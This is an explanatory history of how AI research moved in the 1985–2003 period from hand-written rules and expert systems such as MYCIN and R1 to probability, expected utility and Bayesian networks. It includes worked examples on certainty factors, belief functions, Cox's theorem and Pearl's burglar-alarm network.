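# How AI turned to intelligent agents, probability and decision theory in the 1990s

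## What did AI look like before the 1990s?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that deals with machines able to reason, learn and act. From the 1950s until the late 1980s, most of its leading researchers wrote knowledge into their programs by hand, as symbols and rules. Between about 1985 and 2003, much of the field turned to probability, economists' theory of choice and learning from data. Textbooks came to describe AI as the design of agents, which are anything that perceives an environment and acts on it. The older approach had successes, and its weaknesses explain much of what researchers looked for next.

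### Symbolic AI

Researchers call the older approach symbolic AI. A symbolic program stores knowledge as statements a person could read, such as "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal", and uses formal rules to derive new statements from them. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, claimed that a physical system that manipulates symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

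Such a program usually reasons by proof or search. In 1958 John McCarthy described a hypothetical program, the Advice Taker, that would start from a few axioms about the world and deduce a plan for driving to the airport to catch a plane. A search program starts from the present situation, lists the possible actions, works out the situation each would produce, and repeats this until it finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The two methods overlap, since finding a proof involves searching through possible inference steps.

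By 1965 programs existed that could in principle solve any solvable problem written in logical notation. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the second edition of the field's standard textbook, give two reasons why researchers made little progress this way. Informal knowledge is hard to put into logical form, especially when nobody is certain of it. And a problem that can be solved in principle may take far too much computation to solve in practice. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans, and a problem with a few dozen facts could exhaust any computer that had no guidance about which steps to try first.

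One response was to limit programs to small, simple worlds. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU (1971) gave impressive answers to typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that Winograd later disowned the demonstration. Winograd had carefully scripted its famous dialogue, and the program never worked reliably even with its simulated blocks.

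The other response, which made money, was to give programs far more knowledge about a narrow subject so that they needed to search less.

### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that answers questions in a narrow field using rules or models that its builders obtain from specialists. One of the best-known examples, MYCIN, advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with bacterial infections. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student at Stanford, developed it in the 1970s with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen.

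*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), describes a design with two parts, a knowledge base and a separate inference engine. The knowledge base holds medical facts and associations, mostly as rules of the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude there is evidence that C is true". The inference engine applies them. MYCIN's engine mainly worked backwards from a goal. For example, to find out about C using the rules "if B, then C" and "if A, then B", it would go from C back to B and from B back to A, then prompt the doctor to say whether A was true. The chain of rules also serves as an explanation that a doctor can read and criticise.

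MYCIN had about 450 rules. According to Russell and Norvig, it performed as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors. Its builders had no general theory from which to derive these rules, so they got them from long interviews with specialists, work that became known as "knowledge engineering". Because medical evidence is seldom conclusive, they also attached numerical "certainty factors" to conclusions and devised their own arithmetic for them. In his foreword to the book about MYCIN, Newell calls it the granddaddy of expert systems, but adds that its own laboratory preferred to give that title to DENDRAL, an earlier program that identified chemical structures.

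R1 configured orders for the VAX-11/780, a computer sold by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The computer came in many variants, each with about 90 components, and customers' orders often left out parts that the machine needed. R1 added the missing parts and drew diagrams showing the technician where everything went. In *R1*, its creator John McDermott (1980) reports that the program had 772 rules, 480 of them about configuration, and a database describing 420 components. In rough English, one rule was that if a disk drive with two ports has no controller yet, and two unused controllers of the right type are available, the drive should be assigned to both. R1 worked forwards from the order. On each cycle, it found every rule whose conditions matched the current state of the design and carried out one of them. An average order took 1,056 such steps and two and a half minutes of computing.

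In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 orders, spending an hour or two on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After its rules were corrected, R1 configured all 50 orders properly. Retesting it on the same orders was a poor way to estimate its error rate on new ones, but DEC was satisfied, and R1 handled over 500 more orders in roughly the first half of 1980. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

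### Where hand-written rules struggled

McDermott attributed R1's success to having enough knowledge at each step, with a single exception, to tell an acceptable choice from an unacceptable one. The program therefore almost never had to undo anything. Few other fields have choices as clear-cut as whether a cable fits.

Logic deals in statements that are true or false, but in medicine, and in any task that involves a camera or a microphone, the evidence often only makes some conclusions more likely than others. Certainty factors were one attempt to handle this uncertainty. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, describes such confidence estimates in expert systems as the product of arbitrarily assigned rules.

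Expert systems also struggled with change. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists the inability to learn among their main failings, since the world they described kept changing. He also calls them brittle, meaning that their answers became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. A human specialist who meets an unfamiliar case can at least fall back on common sense.

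All of this made the knowledge expensive, and the expense continued after a system was built. By 1989, Haigh notes, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote the technology, insisted (and still does) that a few hundred well-chosen rules can match a highly skilled professional. He may be right about a newly finished system, but his claim applies only to narrow fields and leaves out the work of keeping the rules accurate. When Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to encode everyday common sense, in 1983, he estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules without becoming the system he had in mind, partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build.

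Faulty reasoning did not cause every failure, though. Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's work, so even a program that solved it would have saved doctors little effort.

### The AI winter

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The US military's research agency, DARPA, responded in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included self-driving vehicles. Large companies set up AI groups, and start-ups sold them "shells" (inference engines with an empty knowledge base) and expensive workstations for Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Russell and Norvig estimate that the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

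Some insiders were nervous well before the boom ended. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who worked on R1) spoke of "deep unease". He described a worst case, which he thought unlikely, in which the military programme collapsed, the start-ups failed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

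Much of the decline happened within a few years. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook the Lisp machines. Companies selling expert-system shells found that customers wanted systems already filled with knowledge about their own business. Acquiring that knowledge was most of the cost, and customers who bought an empty shell still had to pay for it. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and, according to Haigh, reached bottom only around 1999. It did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

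Attendance reflects money and fashion more than it reflects research. Grants became harder to get, but Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the subject in large numbers. In 1991 the two main American computing societies made AI and robotics one of ten areas that every computer science student should cover. Historians also disagree about how many AI winters there were. Senator counts an earlier one in the mid-1970s, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the British government. Haigh argues that AI grew steadily in the 1970s and that the winter of the late 1980s was the first real one.

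The researchers who stayed in AI had lost faith in rules and were more open to other ideas. The two most important were already old and came from outside the field.

### Probability as degree of belief

People often think of a probability as a frequency, the share of coin tosses that come up heads. In the Bayesian tradition, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes a hypothesis, given what they know. A doctor can then speak of a 9% chance that one particular patient is ill, although the patient either is ill or isn't. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing such a belief when evidence arrives:

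P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that 1% of people have some illness, and that a test detects 90% of those who are ill but wrongly flags 9% of those who are healthy. Someone tests positive. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive. The other 990 are healthy, and about 89 of them test positive too. So only 9 of roughly 98 positive results belong to people who are ill:

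P(ill | positive) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09

The answer is about 9%, far lower than most people guess, because there are many more healthy people than ill ones. A hand-written rule such as "if the test is positive, conclude that the patient is ill" would be wrong here about ten times in eleven. Bayes' rule also shows how evidence accumulates. If a second test is also positive, the probability rises to about 50%, provided that the errors of the two tests are independent.

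AI researchers knew this mathematics but mostly avoided it. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, says they did so because it seemed to require so many numbers. A table giving a probability for every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion entries.

### Expected utility

A belief does not settle what to do. Should the doctor treat a patient who has a 9% chance of being ill? That depends on how bad the various outcomes would be, and the usual way to express this is a utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how strongly the decision maker prefers them. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

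EU(a) = Σ P(s | a, e) × U(s)

Here *a* is the action, *e* is the evidence so far, *s* is a possible outcome and *U(s)* is its utility. The sum is over all possible outcomes. Decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, and AI researchers later defined a rational agent as one that chooses this way.

To continue the example, we can invent utilities of 100 for being healthy and untreated, 90 for being healthy but needlessly treated, 80 for being ill and treated, and 0 for being ill and untreated. After one positive test, treatment has an expected utility of about 89 and waiting about 91, so the doctor should wait. After the second positive test, treatment has an expected utility of about 85 and waiting about 50, so the doctor should treat. The decision changes because the probability of illness has risen, while the doctor's preferences have stayed the same. With these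 utilities, treatment is the better choice once that probability passes one in nine.

In economics, the theory goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. In statistics, Leonard Savage extended the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by deriving probabilities as well as utilities from a person's consistent choices.

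### Chronology, 1985–2003

The dates below come mainly from Russell and Norvig, Haigh and Poole and Mackworth.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Peter Cheeseman publishes "In Defense of Probability", a sign of renewed interest in the subject within AI. |
| 1986 | Attendance at AI conferences peaks. Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman promote expert systems that follow decision theory instead of imitating an expert's steps. |
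| 1987 | DARPA abandons its autonomous land vehicle. |
| 1988 | Judea Pearl publishes *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, on networks that make large probability models manageable. Richard Sutton publishes temporal-difference learning, a method for learning from delayed results. |
| 1992 | Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan publish their paper on Q-learning, a way to learn from rewards which action is best in each situation. |
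| 1995 | Russell and Norvig publish the first edition of their textbook, with the intelligent agent as its unifying theme. |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue defeats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. |
| 1998 | Two more textbooks, one by Poole and colleagues and one by Nils Nilsson, adopt the agent perspective. |
| 1999 | Conference attendance reaches its low point at about this time. |
| 2003 | Russell and Norvig's second edition adds sections on game theory and on mechanism design, the choice of rules for self-interested participants. |

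## Why did AI researchers accept probability?

For most of the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers generally did not accept probability. As Simon Parsons recounts in The Knowledge Engineering Review, the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence met in 1985 because a group of researchers felt that their views on probability were not getting a fair hearing. Most of their colleagues thought that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data for realistic applications.

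### The objections to numbers

The doubts were at least sixteen years old by then. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) accepted that a reasoning program would eventually need to make statements about the probabilities of events, but they objected to attaching a probability to every sentence the program stored. For sentences containing "all" or "some", they saw no clear way to choose a number that matched how strongly people believe them. They also pointed out that people ordinarily lack the information to supply the numbers, so a program that required them could not express what people know.

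McCarthy and Hayes gave the example of a telephone call. If you look up someone's number and dial it, you will normally reach them. But the page may be torn out of the phone book, the telephone system may have failed, or the person may have fallen ill, and the list of possible mishaps is endless. McCarthy and Hayes suggested letting a program conclude, without giving a number, that the call will "probably" succeed unless it has information to the contrary. They warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

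A full probability table needs a number for every combination of facts, so each added fact makes it harder to find enough numbers to fill the table. The builders of expert systems in the 1970s had no way to shrink it, so some of them invented their own rules for calculating with uncertainty. Judea Pearl later overcame this objection to probability with networks that need fewer numbers.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

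MYCIN, the program that advised doctors on antibiotics, attached a certainty factor between −1 and 1 to each rule. The number expresses how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. A factor of 1 means that the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 that it disproves it, and 0 that it makes no difference. When two pieces of evidence with positive factors *a* and *b* support the same hypothesis, MYCIN combines them like this:

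combined factor = a + b(1 − a)

With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first piece of evidence covers 60% of the distance to certainty, and the second covers half of what remains. The order of the evidence makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1.

The formula goes wrong when the two pieces of evidence are connected. Suppose a laboratory result supports a diagnosis with a factor of 0.6, and a second rule, also at 0.6, relies on a ward note that merely copies the laboratory result. The formula gives 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, although the note contains nothing new. MYCIN counts the same evidence twice because each rule's factor stays the same regardless of what evidence the program has already used. Its builders wanted fixed factors so that they could add or remove one rule without revising the others.

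David Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, worked out what the scheme assumed. He first showed that the original definition of a certainty factor contradicted the formula for combining them. Under that definition, a positive factor closes a share of the gap between the current probability and 1, and a negative factor removes a share of the current probability. For example, a hypothesis might have a probability of 0.4 before a doctor considers two findings with factors of 0.7 and −0.5. If the positive finding comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the negative one comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76, although the order in which the doctor reads the findings should not affect her conclusion.

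Heckerman then looked for a definition in terms of probability that would make the scheme consistent, and found infinitely many. One of them reproduces MYCIN's formula exactly. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

λ = P(evidence | hypothesis true) / P(evidence | hypothesis false)

For evidence that supports the hypothesis, the certainty factor is then 1 − 1/λ. A factor of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 to a ratio of 2. By Bayes' rule, we can multiply the ratios if the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece doesn't change the probability of the other. The product is 5, which gives a certainty factor of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, the same as MYCIN's answer.

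So MYCIN's formula amounts to Bayes' rule plus an assumption of independence that its builders had not stated. Probability theory doesn't require that assumption. Once the laboratory result is known, the ward note is equally likely whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so its ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the probability of the diagnosis.

Heckerman found further restrictions. For example, the scheme breaks down when a program must choose among three or more hypotheses of which exactly one is true, as MYCIN routinely did. Heckerman added that the scheme's assumptions rarely hold in practical applications. Yet MYCIN performed as well as experts. He thought this might be because its performance hardly depended on the numbers, and he cited an analysis in which Gregory Cooper and William Clancey altered the certainty factors and found little effect. If he was right, MYCIN's success was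 poor evidence for certainty factors, but engineers also had little practical reason to replace them.

### Cheeseman's defence

At another conference in 1985, Peter Cheeseman of the research institute SRI International made a blunt case for probability. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) claimed that all the new schemes for handling uncertainty were unnecessary and that their inventors had misunderstood what a probability is.

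Cheeseman's argument starts from the Bayesian definition of probability as a degree of belief given some evidence. People who define it as a frequency run into difficulties with small samples. If an event has happened in the only trial so far, its frequency is 100%, but nobody should be certain that it will happen again. A doctor whose patient has a combination of symptoms never recorded before would have no probability to work with. Cheeseman thought the demand for vast amounts of data came from the frequency definition. Someone who treats probability as belief can start from incomplete information, spread belief as evenly as that information allows, and revise it when observations disagree. Spreading belief in this way is called maximum entropy, and its most common form is assuming independence.

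Critics replied that anyone who spreads probability evenly is claiming knowledge they don't have. If you know that a die is loaded but not which face it favours, they asked, why should a six have a probability of 1/6, as it does with a fair die? Cheeseman answered that the number describes your information about the die, which gives you no reason to favour any face. You do, however, expect to revise the 1/6 after many throws of the loaded die, but not of the fair one. He accepted that this difference matters when you can gather more evidence before deciding, and said that you could represent it with a probability distribution over the probability itself.

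Cheeseman also reexamined an example from MYCIN's builders. An expert had agreed that three findings supported *Streptococcus* as the cause of an infection to degree 0.7, but was uneasy that this seemed to mean they also counted against it to degree 0.3. The builders concluded that a program should keep separate scores for and against. Cheeseman pointed out that they had left out the starting probability. If that was 0.01, the findings raised it to 0.7 and lowered the probability of all other causes from 0.99 to 0.3. The findings therefore counted only in favor of *Streptococcus*, and the 0.3 was the doubt that remained.

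This seems right to me as arithmetic, but the default of spreading belief evenly is less secure, because it depends on how we describe the problem. Cheeseman gave the example of a ship somewhere in the Atlantic. If every square mile is equally likely, the ship is more likely to be at an equatorial latitude than a polar one, because there is more ocean there. That difference disappears if we instead assume that every latitude is equally likely. He concluded that complex cases need careful analysis to find suitable starting probabilities. Someone still has to do that analysis, which was a large part of McCarthy and Hayes's worry.

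### Zadeh and vague words

Lotfi Zadeh of Berkeley, who invented fuzzy sets, thought that probability could not express much of what people say. Zadeh (1985), in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, asked how probability would represent the sentence "it is very likely that Mary is young". "Likely" is a vague probability and "young" is a vague description. In fuzzy logic, a person belongs to the set of young people to some degree between 0 and 1. A woman of 32 might be young to degree 0.6. Checking her birth certificate would not change the 0.6, because the vagueness is in the word "young".

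Zadeh gave further examples in Clark, Baldwin and colleagues' *Responses to "An AI View of the Treatment of Uncertainty"*, a debate published in the late 1980s. In one, three rules classify a quantity as small, medium or large based on two other quantities, and the program must find an answer for a case that no rule matches exactly. Fuzzy logic can do this because it can apply rules that match only partly. Zadeh noted that engineers were already using this kind of inference in industrial control.

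Cheeseman replied that probability could handle vague categories too. A program could describe a typical member of the category, then calculate how likely an object's features would be if it belonged. In a companion paper, *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, he argued that fuzzy methods were needed only by people who insisted that probabilities were frequencies. The statistician Dennis Lindley was more combative. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he issued a challenge that anything the alternative methods could do, probability could do better.

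Much of this dispute was about two different problems. Probability deals with uncertainty about whether a statement is true, and fuzzy logic deals with imprecision in what the statement means. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) takes the same view. The two conflict when someone uses fuzzy degrees as degrees of belief. One common fuzzy rule gives "A and B" the lower of the degrees of A and B. For a fair coin, heads and tails each have degree 0.5, so the rule would also give 0.5 to "heads and tails on the same toss", when the correct value is zero.

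### Shafer and missing evidence

Glenn Shafer objected more directly to the Bayesian position. He held that we sometimes lack the evidence to give a statement any probability, and that we shouldn't invent one. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, Shafer (1985) gives the example of Fred, who speaks truthfully 80% of the time and otherwise says whatever comes into his head. Fred announces that the streets outside are slippery. If he is being truthful, they are slippery, but if he is being careless, they may or may not be. Shafer therefore assigns a belief of 0.8 to "slippery" and 0 to "not slippery", and leaves the remaining 0.2 uncommitted. He calls such an assignment a belief function.

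A Bayesian needs two more numbers: *p*, the probability that the streets were slippery before Fred spoke, and *q*, the chance that a careless remark of his happens to be true. The answer is then:

P(slippery | remark) = (0.8p + 0.2pq) / (0.8p + 0.2pq + 0.2(1 − p)(1 − q))

If *p* and *q* are both 0.5, the formula gives 0.9. If *p* is 0.1 instead, it gives 0.5. Shafer accepted that the formula was better when there was good evidence for both numbers. When there wasn't, he found his own argument more convincing. He rejected the reply that some correct value of *q* must exist even if nobody knows it. In his view, Fred's careless remarks might not resemble a game of chance.

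Belief functions can also be combined. Suppose a thermometer that works 99% of the time indicates that the streets can't be icy. Fred and the thermometer can't both be right, so Shafer removes that possibility, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792, and rescales the others. Belief in "slippery" falls to 0.04, and belief in "not slippery" is 0.95. With this method, called Dempster's rule, a program can add or remove evidence freely, which appealed to builders of expert systems. But the rule works only for independent evidence. When Shafer assumes that Fred tends to be careless whenever the thermometer is broken, he has to build a new model, which gives a belief of 0.005 in "slippery". A careless user of belief functions would therefore have the same problem with double counting as MYCIN.

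Kathryn Laskey raised a different difficulty in *Belief in Belief Functions*, describing two situations that produce identical belief functions but call for different Bayesian probabilities. She also noted that belief functions lacked the axiomatic foundation of probability theory, and that Shafer thought they did not need one.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued that anyone who accepts a few modest requirements for degrees of belief must accept the rules of probability. Hardly anyone in AI knew the result. In *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986) restated it as seven properties and used them to identify where each rival scheme departs from probability.

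| Property | What it requires | Schemes that depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Each statement is precise enough to be true or false. | Fuzzy logic for vague events |
| Scalar continuity | A single real number expresses a degree of belief. | Belief functions, as a side effect |
| Completeness | Every well-defined statement can have a degree of belief. | Belief functions |
| Context dependency | Belief in one statement can depend on belief in others. | |
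| Hypothetical conditioning | Belief in "Q and R" depends on belief in Q and belief in R given Q. | Fuzzy logic that takes the lower degree |
| Complementarity | Belief in Q determines belief in "not Q", and one falls as the other rises. | Belief functions, as a side effect |
| Consistency | Logically equivalent statements get equal belief. | |

The original certainty factors have no place in the table because they contradicted themselves.

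The main step of the proof uses hypothetical conditioning. Let *F* be the function that turns belief in Q and belief in R given Q into belief in "Q and R". We can build up the statement "Q and R and S" by joining Q and R first, or by joining R and S first. Both routes must give the same answer, so *F* must satisfy:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If *F* is also continuous and increasing, the only solutions are multiplication and rescaled versions of it. After rescaling, P(Q and R) = P(Q) × P(R | Q). Bayes' rule follows, because "Q and R" is the same statement as "R and Q". Complementarity then leads to the rule that the probabilities of Q and "not Q" add up to 1.

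Anyone who accepts the seven properties must also accept probability. Shafer didn't accept them, and he could read the theorem as showing that he disagreed about completeness, which he already knew. Horvitz and colleagues replied that decision analysts can assess a person's belief in any well-defined statement once a decision depends on it. They also noted that the theorem covers how to keep beliefs consistent, but not which statements to consider or what numbers to start from. They described choosing the statements as particularly difficult, and Shafer likewise thought that designing the argument was the deepest challenge for AI.

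### The Dutch book argument

The other main justification for probability is that people whose degrees of belief break its rules can be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose that your degree of belief in rain tomorrow is the price at which you would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If your beliefs in rain and in no rain are both 0.6, a bookmaker can sell you a ticket on each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so you lose 20 cents. If both beliefs were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from you for 80 cents and you would have to pay out $1. You avoid a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1. Similar bets justify the other rules of probability.

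The argument assumes that you would buy or sell a bet at the same price, and that you value small sums of money in proportion to their size. Someone with Shafer's views could reject the first assumption. She might pay up to 80 cents for a ticket on slippery streets but sell one for no less than a dollar, and no bookmaker could guarantee a profit from her.

Philippe Smets, who also contributed to the debate Clark and colleagues published, offered a compromise. He kept belief functions for beliefs and converted them into probabilities only when someone had to bet. The conversion divides uncommitted belief equally among the possibilities it covers. Fred's uncommitted 0.2 would become 0.1 for each answer, so the betting probability of slippery streets would be 0.9. This makes the bets safe from a Dutch book, but the result depends on how we list the possibilities, a weakness it shares with Cheeseman's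 even spread.

### Speech recognition

While these arguments went on, engineers at IBM had been using probability for years, without waiting for AI researchers to accept it. Many people working on language thought that a computer needed extensive knowledge of the world to understand a sentence. A standard example was the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". The sentences look alike, but a reader has to know that fruit flies exist to understand "flies" correctly in both.

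In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM set this problem aside and treated speech recognition as guessing words from sounds. Bayes' rule divides the task in two. The program looks for the words that give the highest value of:

P(sounds | words) × P(words)

The group used a hidden Markov model, which treats the speaker's words as a sequence of hidden states that produces a sequence of observations, the sounds. Each state depends only on the one before it, so the program needs the probability that one word follows another. It can estimate this by counting pairs of words in a large body of text. Suppose a sound fits "right" and "write" equally well and the previous word was "the". If "the right" is fifty times as common as "the write" in the text, the program chooses "right" without anyone having to write a rule of grammar.

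Machine-readable text was scarce. According to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, IBM got most of its text from about 100 million words of legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe spoken sentences drawn from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. In the late 1980s IBM applied the same techniques to translation. By about 1992 statistical parsing had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research, helped by rapidly falling prices for processors and storage. By the end of the 1990s, people could buy Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which transcribed continuous speech on a home computer.

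IBM did not regard Jelinek's work as AI, even though the US military's research agency had classed its own 1970s speech programme as AI. One of the most successful uses of probability in language therefore developed largely outside the dispute between Cheeseman, Zadeh and Shafer.

### What changed researchers' minds

Argument alone probably changed few minds. Cox's theorem had been in print for forty years when Horvitz and colleagues called it obscure, and it persuaded neither Zadeh nor Shafer. In the debate of the late 1980s, many contributors favoured choosing different methods for different problems. One of them, John Fox, quoted the expert-systems researcher Randall Davis as saying he knew of no project that had succeeded or failed because of how it handled uncertainty. Fox also quoted two researchers who thought poor handling of uncertainty was holding expert systems back, but Davis's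 remark fits what Cooper and Clancey found in MYCIN.

The arguments did show that probability didn't require a frequency for everything, and that certainty factors had always depended on probabilistic assumptions. That made probability the natural choice once it became practical. It became practical for expert systems with Pearl's networks and with programs such as Pathfinder, which diagnosed lymph node diseases. Haigh quotes Russell as saying that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps took up probability within a few years of Pearl's work. They had heard the philosophical case before then, so I would give more of the credit to the usable method.

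In speech recognition, data and computing power mattered most. The mathematics of the IBM system was ready well before the system was useful, but the program needed a night to process each sentence, which was too slow for most customers. Cheaper computers and larger collections of text made the system practical, and researchers didn't first have to agree on what a probability is.

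## How do Bayesian networks work, and what did they achieve?

Bayesian networks made probability practical for expert systems by reducing the number of probabilities people had to supply. A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, is a graph of uncertain facts or quantities, called variables. Arrows show which variables directly influence others, and each variable has a small table of probabilities. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, did much of the early work, and his *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) became the standard account.

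### Conditional independence

MYCIN's formula treated all evidence as conditionally independent. A Bayesian network makes that assumption only where its designer thinks it is justified. The second edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, in its chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives the example of a dentist whose steel probe may catch in a patient's tooth. A toothache makes a catch more likely, because both are signs of a cavity. But if we already know that there is a cavity, the toothache adds nothing, so the two signs are conditionally independent:

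P(catch | toothache, cavity) = P(catch | cavity)

To see why this saves numbers, start with a formula that holds for any set of variables, the chain rule:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The left side is the joint probability, the probability that all the variables have these particular values together. The chain rule alone saves nothing, because the table for the last variable needs a row for every combination of the others. In a Bayesian network, the variables with arrows pointing to a variable are its parents. If each variable is conditionally independent of the earlier ones once we know its parents, we can drop everything else from its table:

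P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The symbol Π means to multiply the terms for all the variables. The only restriction on the graph is that following the arrows must never lead back to the same variable. With 30 yes-or-no variables, each with five parents, the tables need 30 × 2⁵ = 960 numbers, while the full joint table needs more than a billion.

### The burglar alarm

Pearl's best-known example, which Russell and Norvig adopted, is about a house with a burglar alarm that minor earthquakes sometimes set off. Two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to phone the owner at work if they hear the alarm. John sometimes mistakes a ringing telephone for the alarm, and Mary sometimes misses the alarm because she likes loud music.

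| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | None | 0.001 |
| Earthquake | None | 0.002 |
| Alarm | Burglary, Earthquake | 0.95 with both, 0.94 with a burglary only, 0.29 with an earthquake only, 0.001 with neither |
| John calls | Alarm | 0.90 if it rings, 0.05 if it doesn't |
| Mary calls | Alarm | 0.70 if it rings, 0.01 if it doesn't |

The tables hold 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 numbers, according to lecture slides from the University of Minnesota Duluth. A full joint table for five yes-or-no variables has 32 entries, but only 31 have to be supplied because all 32 add up to 1.

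Suppose both neighbours call. How likely is a burglary? If the alarm is ringing, the probability that both call is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. If it isn't, the probability is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Next we need the probability that the alarm rings, averaged over whether there is an earthquake:

P(alarm | burglary) = 0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.94 ≈ 0.9400

P(alarm | no burglary) = 0.002 × 0.29 + 0.998 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0016

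We can then work out how probable the two calls are in each case, and multiply by the starting probability of that case:

P(burglary, both call) = 0.001 × (0.9400 × 0.63 + 0.0600 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.00059

P(no burglary, both call) = 0.999 × (0.0016 × 0.63 + 0.9984 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.00149

P(burglary | both call) = 0.00059 / (0.00059 + 0.00149) ≈ 0.28

So a burglary is still less likely than not. In a million such days, both neighbours would call on about 2,080, and there would be a burglary on about 590 of those. On about 500, both neighbours would call by mistake when there was no alarm, and on the rest an earthquake or a fault would have set the alarm off.

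The network has no variables for Mary's music or John's telephone. The probabilities 0.70 and 0.05 already account for their effects, along with those of a dead battery, a passing helicopter and every other mishap. This is one answer to McCarthy and Hayes's worry about the endless list of things that can go wrong with a telephone call. Someone still has to choose the probabilities, but can do so without listing everything that might go wrong.

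### Explaining away

If the owner instead knows only that the alarm is ringing, the same arithmetic puts the probability of a burglary at about 37%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, that probability falls to about 0.3%, because the earthquake is enough to account for the alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent until we learn that the alarm is ringing. After that, evidence for one is evidence against the other, an effect researchers call explaining away.

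Rules with fixed strengths, such as MYCIN's, cannot lower the probability of one cause when another explains the evidence. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, give the example of a rule that treats peritonitis (an inflammation inside the abdomen) as evidence of appendicitis. If a patient has vaginal bleeding, she is more likely to have a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, and therefore more likely to have peritonitis. The rule would then raise the probability of appendicitis, which should instead fall because the pregnancy would explain the peritonitis.

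### Building a network

The designer of a network starts with root causes, then adds the things they influence, and gives each new variable only the parents that affect it directly. In Russell and Norvig's alarm network, starting with the phone calls and working back to the causes adds two arrows to the graph. That version needs 13 numbers, some of them hard to judge, such as the probability of an earthquake given that the alarm rang and there was a burglary. A worse order needs all 31. Every version can represent the same joint probabilities, but only the causal order fully uses the independence between variables. The causal order also suits doctors, who find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom than how often a symptom indicates a disease.

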